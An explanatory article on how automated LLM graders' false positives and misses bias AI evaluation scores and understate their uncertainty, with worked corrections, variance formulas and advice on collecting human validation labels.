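# Accounting for grader error in the uncertainty of automated AI evaluations

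## What an automated grader adds to an evaluation, and where its errors enter

An AI evaluation measures how a model behaves by giving it a fixed set of prompts, recording its answers and counting how many have some property, such as being correct or harmful. People can judge a few hundred answers, but judging tens of thousands is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a *grader*, a language model or smaller classifier that assigns each answer a verdict. Researchers often call this arrangement "LLM-as-a-judge".

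A score produced this way can be off because other prompts would have given a somewhat different number, or because the grader makes mistakes. Ordinary error bars account only for the choice of prompts and assume the grader's verdicts are correct. Many published scores rest on the same assumption; *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes reporting raw verdicts with neither correction nor error bars as common practice. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the decisions that depend on such scores include whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it.

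### A two-stage evaluation

The MLCommons consortium's jailbreak benchmark, for example, tests how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 264 hazardous requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with eleven known jailbreak techniques. An automated grader built from language models checked each answer for a refusal, decoded the answer where necessary, scored it on two scales and applied a fixed rule to classify it as violating or not. The grader marked 11.08% of answers to plain requests and 18.65% of answers to jailbreaks as violating.

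Those two percentages are *raw scores*. A raw score, p, is the share of outputs that the grader marks positive, where "positive" means whatever the evaluation is counting (here, harm). MLCommons wants to know the *true rate*, θ, which is the share that humans would mark positive if they reviewed every output. The *evaluation set* is the n outputs that only the grader scores.

Measuring how far p differs from θ requires people to label some outputs by hand. The *validation set* is a smaller set of m outputs that both humans and the grader have scored, used to measure the grader's errors. A *tuning set* also has human labels, but developers use it to write the grader's prompt, train the grader or choose its threshold. Keeping the two sets separate matters because a grader chosen for doing well on certain labels will tend to do better on those labels than on others. Maple and colleagues used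 their 859 human-labelled answers to choose among candidate graders. If the same labels are then used to estimate the chosen grader's error rates, the estimates will probably be a little too low.

Two numbers describe the errors of a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts. *Sensitivity*, q1, is the probability that it marks a truly positive output as positive. *Specificity*, q0, is the probability that it marks a truly negative output as negative. The MLCommons grader marked 16.4% of violating answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as violating, so q1 = 0.836 and q0 = 0.621 when "violating" is the positive label.

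*Youden's J* combines them as J = q1 + q0 − 1. This equals q1 − (1 − q0), the rate at which the grader flags harmful answers minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that flags both kinds equally often, in which case its verdicts carry no information about θ. The MLCommons figures give J = 0.457, which is not unusually bad. In Fiedler's tests on maths and biology exam questions, estimates of J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the grader, the subject and the model that wrote the answers.

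Anthropic asks evaluators to check graders against human experts' labels and report the agreement. That is a sensible minimum, but a single agreement figure can mislead because it depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader correctly labels 90% of truly positive outputs (q1 = 0.9) and 70% of truly negative ones (q0 = 0.7). It will agree with humans on 72% of outputs if a tenth of them are truly positive, and on 88% if nine tenths are.

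### From the true rate to the raw score

The equation that links p to θ comes from epidemiology, where it describes how an imperfect diagnostic test distorts the apparent prevalence of a disease. The tutorial *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the law of total probability, which here amounts to noticing that flagged answers have two origins. A share θ of all answers is truly harmful, and the grader flags a fraction q1 of those. The remaining 1 − θ is harmless, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction 1 − q0 of it. Adding the two:

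p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in θ:

p = θ(q1 + q0 − 1) + (1 − q0) = θJ + (1 − q0)

So the raw score is a linear function of the true rate. A model with no harmful answers would score 1 − q0, the false-positive rate. The raw score rises from there with slope J, so an imperfect grader also shrinks real differences. With J = 0.6, a ten-point change in the true rate changes the raw score by six points.

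In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a grader with specificity 0.7 and sensitivity 0.9, for which the equation becomes p = 0.6θ + 0.3.

| True rate θ | Raw score p | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | +0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The raw score is too high when the true rate is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. At 0.75, wrong flags and misses cancel. Out of 1,000 answers with 750 truly positive, this grader misses 75 positives and wrongly flags 75 of the 250 negatives, so its total is correct even though it grades 150 answers wrongly. In general, the errors cancel at a true rate of (1 − q0) / [(1 − q0) + (1 − q1)].

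Safety evaluations mostly look for uncommon behaviour, and when behaviour is uncommon the raw score exaggerates how often it occurs. Good graders reduce this problem but don't remove it. The best harm grader compared in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) matched human labels on 92.3% of answers in one dataset but still flagged 5.8% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a perfectly safe model would score 5.8% harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a far worse case, in which human labellers found only 1,437 of 6,642 answers flagged by an automated grader to be harmful. Some of the attacks in that study generate very large numbers of attempts and keep whatever the grader flags, so the grader's mistakes accumulate and the proportion doesn't indicate what an ordinary test would find.

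The equation can also show that measured error rates do not apply to the data being scored. The MLCommons grader's false-positive rate was 37.9%, so every raw score should be at least that high, yet the two reported scores are 11.08% and 18.65%. Solving the equation for θ with the higher score gives (0.1865 − 0.379) / 0.457, or about −42%, which is impossible. Chance in the labelled sample is unlikely to explain this. Even if only 100 of the 859 labelled answers had been safe, and treating them as independent, the false-positive rate would be uncertain by about 5 points either way, and it is 19 points above the higher score. More plausibly, the grader erred less often on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled ones, which came from 15 prompts and a different panel of twelve models. Perhaps the labelled set held fewer plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Maple and colleagues warn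 against taking the absolute rates as precise, and base their grades on comparisons with a reference model.

### Bias, variance and the limits of more grading

The gap between p and θ is a *bias*. If the study were repeated many times, the scores would centre on p instead of θ. *Variance* is the scatter of those scores around their centre. Scatter is usually measured by the *standard error*, the typical distance between one study's result and the average over repetitions. For a share p of n independent outputs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

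The plain half of the MLCommons test had 264 × 8 = 2,112 answers. With a raw score of 11.08%, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. A 95% *confidence interval*, which extends roughly two standard errors to each side, runs from 9.7% to 12.4%. This interval looks precise, but the calculation does not account for the grader's mistakes.

An interval's *coverage* is the proportion of repeated studies in which it contains the true value, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Lee and colleagues simulated their grader with 1,000 outputs in the evaluation set and 200 in the validation set, using 21 true rates and 10,000 repetitions. Intervals around the raw score had coverage near zero at all but a few true rates. Intervals around the corrected score that also allowed for uncertainty in the estimated error rates had coverage close to 95% at every true rate.

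Grading more outputs narrows the uncorrected interval around the wrong value. Suppose the true rate is 0.10 and the raw score therefore converges to 0.36, more than three times the true rate. The interval is about 0.33 to 0.39 with 1,000 outputs, and about 0.357 to 0.363 with 100,000.

If q0 and q1 were known exactly, inverting the line to solve for θ would remove the bias. In practice, both are estimated from the validation set, and a different validation set would have given different values. Lee and colleagues show that this uncertainty remains even as n grows without limit, since the width of the corrected interval then depends entirely on how many human labels were used to estimate each error rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evaluation set alone gives a biased estimate and the validation set alone gives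 a noisy one, so the useful methods combine them.

### Where uncertainty about the grader comes from

A grader's error rates are uncertain partly because the validation set is finite. Verdicts also vary between runs and with the grader's prompt or threshold, error rates shift with the data, and human labellers sometimes disagree. These problems do not all affect an error bar in the same way.

With a small validation set, it can be unclear whether a grader is informative at all. When Fiedler used Mistral Large to grade biology answers by Gemma 3 12B, the estimate of J was 0.094, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.247. The interval includes zero, so the grader might have been uninformative on those labels.

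Randomness between runs is the most visible source of grader error, but it often does the least harm to an average score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models better answered each of 500 prompts, then repeated the test unchanged. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's output, was zero. On average, the verdict still changed between win, loss and tie on 21.2% of prompts from one run to another, but the overall score moved by about one point in a hundred because the changes mostly cancelled out. Among newer models, Claude 4.6 Opus gave practically identical marks at temperature zero in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not.

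Random flips in the grader's verdicts that are independent from one output to the next are already reflected in the ordinary standard error, so they do not make it too small. They are a serious problem for anyone relying on single verdicts, for instance to select answers for safety review. Running the grader several times and averaging reduces them, though the budget may be better spent on sampling the evaluated model again. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that variation from asking the evaluated model again was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variation from grading the same answer again. Averaging does not reduce bias in one direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay graders, concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate" after finding that the graders' scores were consistent but wrong.

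Changing the grader's instructions can change the score. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and also dropped some other instructions, the score fell by 4.09 points, much more than it varied between unchanged runs. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which studies graders of tool-using agents, found that replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction cut agreement with the reference labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points, while changing the temperature moved agreement by at most 0.6 points. The effect of the format differed in size with another grader and another evaluated model, and on hard queries it even differed in direction. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The developers of the MLCommons grader tuned it to miss few harmful answers, which tends to raise the number of false flags. A corrected score can still be valid if the validation set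 went through exactly the same prompt and threshold as the evaluation set; otherwise, the estimated error rates are those of a different grader.

Error rates that change with the data are harder to guard against, because the validation set alone can't show whether it differs from the outputs that matter. The impossible negative rate at MLCommons is probably an example. Fiedler found another in biology, where the grader Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the accuracy of four safety graders varied with the attack, the attacked model and the kind of harm, and averaged only slightly better than chance. Humans in that study labelled only answers that another automated grader had flagged, so difficult cases were heavily over-represented and the average probably understates the graders' accuracy on a normal mix.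 The variation between conditions is more worrying than the low average, because a larger validation set drawn from the wrong conditions would only estimate the wrong error rates more precisely.

All these calculations treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that labellers agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disputes, but *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) treats part of the disagreement as a property of the item that further labelling will not remove.

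## How much uncertainty is lost when the grader is treated as fixed

Suppose a developer gives a model 2,000 prompts and an automated grader flags 610 of the answers as harmful, so the raw score is p = 0.305. People then label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same test. They find 30 harmful answers, of which the grader had flagged 27, and 170 harmless ones, of which it had correctly passed 136. That puts sensitivity at q1 = 27/30 = 0.9, specificity at q0 = 136/170 = 0.8 and Youden's J at 0.7. Solving p = θJ + (1 − q0) for the true rate gives:

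θ = (p + q0 − 1)/J = (0.305 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 0.15

The developer's best estimate is therefore that 15% of answers are harmful, about half the raw score. The result's apparent precision depends on how the developer uses the 200 labels. Some evaluators ignore such labels when they compute the score, and report the raw score with the ordinary standard error for 2,000 outputs. Others correct the score but treat 0.9 and 0.8 as exact. A more careful evaluator corrects the score and includes the uncertainty in those two numbers in the final interval.

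| Practice | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.305 | 0.010 | 0.285 to 0.325 |
| Corrected, error rates treated as exact | 0.150 | 0.015 | 0.121 to 0.179 |
| Corrected, uncertainty carried through | 0.150 | 0.042 | 0.068 to 0.232 |

The raw interval is narrow and too high, with even its lower end nearly twice the corrected estimate. Correcting the score while treating the error rates as exact puts the interval in the right place but leaves it 2.8 times too narrow. It extends 0.029 to each side of an estimate whose typical error is 0.042, so over repeated studies it would contain the true rate only about 51% of the time, assuming the errors follow a normal curve. A developer who had promised to keep harmful answers below 20% would think the promise was safe after reading the middle row, but would have reason to doubt it after reading the last.

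### Where the extra variance comes from

The corrected estimate is calculated from three inputs, each of which comes from a sample. The *delta method* approximates the estimate's variance by treating the calculation as a straight line close to the estimate. For each input, the analyst squares the slope (how much the result changes per unit change in that input) and multiplies it by the input's variance. The three inputs come from different outputs, so their errors are independent, and the three products add up to the approximate variance.

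Differentiating (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1) gives a slope of 1/J for the raw score, (1 − θ)/J for specificity and −θ/J for sensitivity. Each input is a share, with a variance of the familiar form p(1 − p)/n. Write m1 for the number of truly positive outputs in the validation set and m0 for the number of truly negative ones. The result is the formula that Lee and colleagues use as the basis of their intervals:

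Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

The hat on θ̂ marks an estimate. The p(1 − p)/n term is the sampling error of the raw score, and it is the only term left if the analyst treats the error rates as exact. The other two terms come from estimating specificity on m0 outputs and sensitivity on m1 outputs. The grader shrinks real differences by a factor of J, so the correction divides the score by J. This divides all three variance terms by J², which makes them larger.

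| Input | Its own standard error | Slope | Resulting error in θ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score (2,000 outputs) | 0.010 | 1.43 | 0.015 | 12% |
| Specificity (170 outputs) | 0.031 | 1.21 | 0.037 | 80% |
| Sensitivity (30 outputs) | 0.055 | −0.21 | 0.012 | 8% |

About 88% of the variance comes from the validation set, and nearly all of that comes from specificity. Because 85% of the answers are harmless, a small error in the estimate of how often the grader flags harmless answers affects many of them. This outweighs the greater uncertainty about sensitivity, which the developer has only 30 harmful answers to estimate from. If the true specificity were 0.77, one standard error lower, the same raw score would correspond to a true rate of 11.2%, compared with 18.5% if specificity were 0.83.

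Grading more outputs reduces this uncertainty only slightly. With unlimited graded outputs, the first term disappears, but the standard error falls only from 0.042 to 0.039, which gives an interval of roughly 0.073 to 0.227.

People found 30 harmful answers in a random sample of 200, so the human labels alone give an estimate of 15%, with a standard error of 0.025 and an interval from 0.10 to 0.20. The corrected interval is two-thirds longer than this, but a developer who treats the grader's error rates as exact would think it was about 40% shorter. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the rate of harm. Estimators such as the joint likelihood described by Chen and colleagues use both kinds of evidence.

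### How the error grows

For a validation set drawn at random, the formula simplifies. About (1 − θ)m of the m labelled outputs will be negative and θm positive, and substituting those counts gives a compact expression for how far the error bar falls short:

true standard error / standard error with fixed error rates = √(1 + (1 − ρ²) n/m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the human label and the grader's verdict across outputs, and ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)]. In the example ρ² is 0.29 and n/m is 10, so the ratio is √(1 + 0.71 × 10), or 2.8. The sample sizes affect this ratio only through the number of labels relative to the number of graded outputs. The following table uses the same grader and true rate and changes only the two sample sizes.

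| Graded outputs (n) | Human labels (m) | True standard error | How many times too narrow | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.042 | 2.8 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 0.029 | 2.0 | 68% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.019 | 1.3 | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.015 | 1.03 | 94% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 8.5 | 18% |

The bottom row is the most worrying because it shows what happens when an evaluator tries to be thorough by grading ten times as many answers. The real uncertainty barely changes, but the reported uncertainty shrinks by a factor of three, and the interval misses the true rate more than four times out of five.

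A better grader helps less than one might expect. If it were right on 95% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless ones, ρ² would be 0.69, and with ten graded outputs per human label the error bar would still be only half as wide as it should be. Dividing by J widens both standard errors by the same factor, so J does not appear separately in their ratio. A poor grader therefore makes the interval very wide even when the analyst treats its error rates as exact.

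These figures rely on a linear approximation, which works when the estimate of J is well away from zero. It works in the example, where the estimate is 0.7 with a standard error of 0.06. The correction divides by J, so the formula is useless for a grader whose J could well be zero, like one that Fiedler tested.

The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the 2,000 answers as on the 200. If its specificity on the larger set were 0.75, a raw score of 0.305 would imply a true rate of 0.085. The interval of 0.068 to 0.232 includes that rate only because it is so wide.

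### Two-step estimation

Econometricians faced this problem long before anyone used language models as graders. They often need a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the inflation that people expect, so they predict it with one regression and use the prediction as an input to another. Adrian Pagan's *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors* (1984) showed that the second regression's estimates can converge to the right coefficients as data accumulate, but its standard errors are generally too small because the usual formula treats the predictions as ordinary data. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel's *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models* (1985) gave a general formula for the missing variance.

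When each step has a single unknown, their result gives the variance of the final estimate as the variance with the first step held fixed, plus the variance of the first-step estimate multiplied by the square of the slope that connects the two estimates. If both steps use some of the same data, there is also a covariance term, which can be positive or negative. In the grader example the two steps use separate outputs, so the covariance is zero and uncertainty in the error rates can only increase the variance. The variance with the first step fixed is 0.00022, and uncertainty in the error rates adds 0.00153.

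Statisticians now often handle such problems with *stacked estimating equations*. Instead of finishing one step and passing its answer to the next, the analyst writes an equation for each unknown and solves them all together. Let v be 1 if the grader flags an output and 0 if it doesn't. The three equations are:

- over validation outputs that people marked positive, Σ(v − q1) = 0
- over validation outputs that people marked negative, Σ(v − (1 − q0)) = 0
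- over the evaluation set, Σ(v − θJ − (1 − q0)) = 0

Solving the equations gives the same 0.9, 0.8 and 0.15 as before. To get the variance, the analyst measures how much the terms in each sum vary, then builds a matrix of slopes showing how each equation changes with each unknown. The equation for the evaluation set has a slope of −J with respect to θ, 1 − θ with respect to q0 and −θ with respect to q1. These are the same weights as in the delta method. Treating the grader as fixed means setting the slopes for q0 and q1 to zero.

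For three proportions, this approach takes more work than the simple formula and gives the same answer, but it also works for evaluations where the simple formula fails. For example, if the model answers each prompt five times, the five answers are not independent. The analyst can add up each prompt's terms and then measure the scatter of the sums. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

### When fixing the grader does no harm

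Treating the grader as fixed loses little uncertainty when the validation set is large compared with the evaluation set, as the table showed. With 2,000 graded outputs, it took 20,000 human labels to bring coverage up to 94%. Collecting that many labels just for validation is unrealistic, since anyone who could do so would have people grade the 2,000 outputs instead. A validation set that large is more plausible when human labels have already accumulated from earlier use of the grader on the same kind of output and the current test is small.

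Treating the grader as fixed is also harmless when the goal is to measure the grader's own verdicts. For example, a company might want to know how often its content filter will block answers once the product is live. The interval from 0.285 to 0.325 is valid for that blocking rate, whether or not a person would agree with the filter's verdicts, but it would be a mistake to describe it as an interval for the rate of harmful answers.

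The ordinary sampling error also depends on which accuracy the evaluator wants to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the US standards agency's statistical guide AI 800-3 in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error suits the wider population and is too large for the fixed list. An evaluator interested only in the 2,000 prompts could therefore shrink the raw-score term in the variance. Even with that term at zero, however, the standard error would be 0.039, so shrinking the term can't make up for leaving out the grader's error.

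Sometimes the slope connecting the two steps is zero, and then first-step errors have almost no effect on the final estimate. In a well-known case from Pagan's work, an analyst tests whether a predicted input has any effect. The ordinary standard error is valid for this test because, under the hypothesis being tested, the prediction's errors are multiplied by a coefficient of zero. The slope for sensitivity, −θ/J, is similarly close to zero when harm is very rare, so it hardly matters how well the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity. But the slope for specificity is then at its largest, so evaluations of rare behaviour benefit little.

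PPI++ starts with the average human label and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts. The adjustment is the difference between the grader's average on the evaluation set and its average on the validation set, multiplied by a weight, λ, that reflects how informative the grader is. If both sets are random samples of the same outputs, the difference is zero on average. Chen and colleagues note that any weight chosen independently of the human labels therefore leaves the estimate unbiased. A slightly wrong λ makes the estimate somewhat less precise but does not bias it. In large samples, the analyst can treat an estimated λ as if it were exact. This is less safe with few labels, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) adds an allowance for the sampling error in λ.

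When the same grader scores two models and makes errors at the same rates on both, some of its error cancels out in the comparison.

The error bar can even be too wide. Suppose each of 2,000 answers has a 10% chance of going to a human reviewer, and the evaluator wants to estimate the share of harmless answers, which is really 85%. One way is to count the harmless answers that reviewers find, divide by 0.1 to scale up, and divide by 2,000. If chance sends 215 answers to review instead of 200, this estimate will tend to be 7.5% too high. Dividing by the observed review rate instead of 0.1 removes the problem, and the standard error falls from 0.062 to 0.025. The observed rate is only an estimate of the known 10%, but using it gives a better answer because its errors offset errors in the count. Murphy and Topel's formula allows for this offset, which is a negative covariance. An analyst who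 ignored it and treated the estimated review rate as exact would report a standard error of 0.062 instead of 0.025.

In the original example, by contrast, the 200 labelled answers are separate from the 2,000 graded ones, so chance errors in the estimated specificity do not tend to offset chance errors in the raw score.

### What evaluators report

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the usual starting point for error bars on AI evaluations. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population and derives standard errors from that, with adjustments for groups of related questions and for comparing models on the same questions. Lee and colleagues point out that this framework assumes the grader's labels are true. In the example, the first row of the first table is calculated under this assumption.

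*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Graders are not the main reason for this low share, since 17.1% of the benchmarks used a language model to judge at least some answers, while 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a known answer, where grading error is usually a smaller concern. The review stops at 2024, and habits may have improved since.

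The 16% figure itself depends on graders. Bean and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to narrow 2,189 articles to 522 before people took over, having checked the model against human labels on 50 articles. Experts then coded the articles that remained. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These problems don't make 16% likely to be wildly wrong, but the true figure is less certain than the reported precision suggests.

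*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 57% reported results from a single run. A further 30% gave a mean and standard deviation over several runs but did not formally test the differences between models. Neither practice accounts for a grader's consistent mistakes.

Researchers who check a grader against people often leave the error bar unchanged. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a survey of studies that use language models to measure social concepts, found 8 tasks across 6 papers with no reported validation. In another study, researchers had a model annotate headlines for four concepts but validated only the one most central to their question. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) is more careful. A person labeled 200 responses, and the paper acknowledges that grader error remains in its results and that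 most individual categories have too few labels to assess separately. The example above also used 200 labels, and its corrected estimate was still uncertain by 8 points either way.

Arawjo says that in published work, researchers commonly measure how well the grader agrees with people, report a phrase like "substantial agreement", and then run ordinary statistical tests on the grader's raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest, for many measures of agreement, when agreement was "almost perfect". One demonstration with a real grader produced a result that looked highly significant but was spurious. This can happen because agreement on individual answers does not tightly limit the error in their average. The grader in the example agrees with people on 163 of 200 answers (81.5%), yet its raw score is double the true rate.

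Arawjo found that, at the time of writing, the widely used evaluation tools Weave and promptfoo offered no measure of uncertainty, so users had to calculate even the ordinary standard error separately.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of voluntary guidelines, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as covering how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. According to Arawjo, the guidelines include quantifying uncertainty with confidence intervals. NIST's later announcement of AI 800-3 covers statistics in more detail, dividing the variation in scores into differences among questions and inconsistency on the same question, but it does not mention grader error. This omission is reasonable for benchmarks with fixed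 answers but serious if evaluators apply the same methods to scores from a language-model grader.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives more specific advice on graders. The network is a group of ten governments and institutions that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to validate a grader against human judgements on a representative sample and check it for bias, and suggests prediction-powered inference as one technique to consider. It also tells them to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart), but it doesn't say that the reported interval should reflect what the validation found. An evaluator could follow both instructions and publish an interval of 0.285 to 0.325, with a note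 that the grader agreed with people 81.5% of the time.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice also leaves grader error out of confidence intervals. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the institute proposes that almost all evaluations include these intervals. It defines them as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. Its example, 83 correct answers out of 100 with an interval of 74% to 89%, accounts only for that variation between questions. The institute warns that a language-model grader can skew results in one direction, and recommends that people spot-check the outputs and that evaluators disclose how much checking they did.

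Disclosing that people checked 200 answers, and what they found, lets readers redo the calculation. But fixing only the checked answers corrects little of the grader's error. If reviewers had checked a random 200 of the 2,000 graded answers and fixed every mistake they found, the other 1,800 would still have had the grader's verdicts, and the score would, on average, have fallen only from 30.5% to about 29%. Using the same 200 labels to estimate the grader's error rates, and adjusting the score for them, lowers it to 15%.

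## Collecting human labels to measure the grader's errors

In the running example, people labelled 200 answers that the developer had drawn at random and that nobody had used to build the grader. Real validation sets often aren't random samples, or they include answers used to build the grader. Neither problem shows up in the standard error, so the developer has to prevent both before the labelling starts.

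### Choosing which outputs to label

Labelling only the answers that the grader flagged would find more harmful answers, but it can't measure the grader's error rates. In the example, the grader flagged 61 of the 200 labelled answers, including 27 of the 30 harmful ones. If the same share of flagged answers were harmful, 200 labels used only on flagged answers would find about 89 harmful ones. But people would never see the harmful answers that the grader missed. Because the grader flagged every answer in the set, its sensitivity would come out at 100% and its specificity at zero, however good or bad it really is.

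Labelling some flagged and some passed answers and pooling them also gives wrong error rates, though less obviously. Suppose the developer picks 100 of the 610 flagged answers and 100 of the 1,390 that the grader passed, and people find 44 harmful answers in the flagged group and 2 in the other. In the pooled labels, the grader caught 44 of 46 harmful answers (96%) and passed 98 of 154 harmless ones (64%). Those rates, combined with the raw score of 0.305, imply a true rate of about −10%. The pooled labels contain too many of the grader's false alarms and too few of its misses because flagged answers make up half of the labelled set but less than a third of the evaluation set.

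The developer can correct this by weighting each label by the inverse of its probability of selection. Each labeled answer that the grader flagged had a 100 in 610 chance of being picked, so it counts as 6.1 answers, while each labeled answer that the grader passed counts as 13.9.

| Grader's verdict and human label | Labelled | Weight | Stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, harmful | 44 | 6.1 | 268 |
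| Flagged, harmless | 56 | 6.1 | 342 |
| Passed, harmful | 2 | 13.9 | 28 |
| Passed, harmless | 98 | 13.9 | 1,362 |

The weighted counts give a sensitivity of 0.91, a specificity of 0.80 and a true rate of 14.8%, all close to the figures from the random sample.

Weighting works only if the developer knows every output's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero. Labelling only flagged answers fails because passed answers have no chance of selection, so no weight can represent them. Convenience samples, which Arawjo describes as common practice, fail because nobody knows the chances. For example, a grader might wrongly flag 10% of short harmless answers and 30% of long ones, with equal numbers of each. If labellers picked only the short ones because they are quicker to read, the measured specificity would be 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the corrected rate would be 26% instead of 15%.

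Arawjo advises drawing outputs for human labeling completely at random within each condition (each model or prompt being compared). Where that is impossible, Arawjo still considers a corrected analysis worthwhile overall, but asks researchers to disclose the problem because the correction's guarantees no longer hold.

### Keeping tuning labels separate

A developer usually tries several prompts, thresholds or models before settling on a grader, and needs labels to choose between them. Suppose ten candidate prompts all have a true specificity of 0.80, and the developer tests each on the same 170 harmless answers and keeps the one with the highest measured specificity. Each measurement will typically be off by about 0.03 in either direction. If the prompts' errors are independent, the chosen prompt's measured specificity will average about 0.85.

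The winner was only lucky on those 170 answers. On the evaluation set it still flags 20% of the harmless answers, so the raw score is still 0.305, and the correction gives:

θ = (0.305 + 0.847 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.847 − 1) = 0.20

The estimate is five points too high, which is more than one standard error. The error bar doesn't reflect this error, and it shrinks from 0.042 to 0.036 because the formula now assumes a better grader. Prompts for the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If the candidates' results had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's apparent specificity would average about 0.83 and the corrected rate would be about 19%. The effect is larger with smaller sets. With 30 harmless answers to test on, the best of ten independent and equally good prompts would appear to have a specificity of about 0.91.

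Reading through the grader's disagreements with the human labels and adjusting the prompt is also tuning, even if it is informal. Arawjo compares it to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant, and notes that developers of grading systems rarely keep separate data for building and validating them.

The simplest remedy is to split the labels at random before anyone looks at them. If the developer in the example set aside 60 of the 200 labels for tuning, the standard error would rise from 0.042 to about 0.049, a small increase compared with the bias of several points that the split removes.

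*Cross-fitting* avoids most of this loss. The developer divides the labels into, say, five groups, tunes the grader on four, measures its errors on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group. Every label is then used for both tuning and measurement, but never for the same version of the grader. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) mentions, as an option, a related method by Zrnic and Candès that uses the same labels to train the grader and to correct its estimates. Cross-fitting suits automatic tuning, such as fitting a threshold or training a classifier, but not editing prompts by hand, because what a person learns from a group in one round still influences their edits when that group becomes the test. Cross-fitting also produces five slightly different graders, and the developer should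 score the evaluation set with those five, not with a sixth tuned on all the labels.

Collecting fresh labels is the cleanest remedy but also the most expensive. It becomes necessary when a grader does badly in validation and the developer revises it in response, because the old validation set has then been used for tuning and cannot also validate the revised grader.

### How many labels to collect

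Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and sets a minimum of 15, below which evalstats, the software released with the paper, reports no corrected statistics. The minimum is based loosely on simulations, in which 15 was about the point where false positives became hardest to control without losing the power to detect real differences. It is also based on earlier work by Eyre and Madras, who found that prediction-powered inference can do worse than the human labels alone when there are very few of them.

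These are minimum numbers for the method to work properly, and a developer who meets them may still learn very little. A random 30 answers from the example would contain only four or five harmful ones. Correcting the score with error rates estimated from those 30 answers would give a standard error of about 0.10, so the interval would extend 20 points to each side. Such a small set may also contain no grading errors, and some formulas would then treat the grader as perfect. A grader that agrees with people on all 30 answers could easily be wrong on 5% of outputs, and an error rate of nearly 10% is still compatible with that result. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers per condition to a yes-or-no validation set, one that the grader wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes, and disclosing them.

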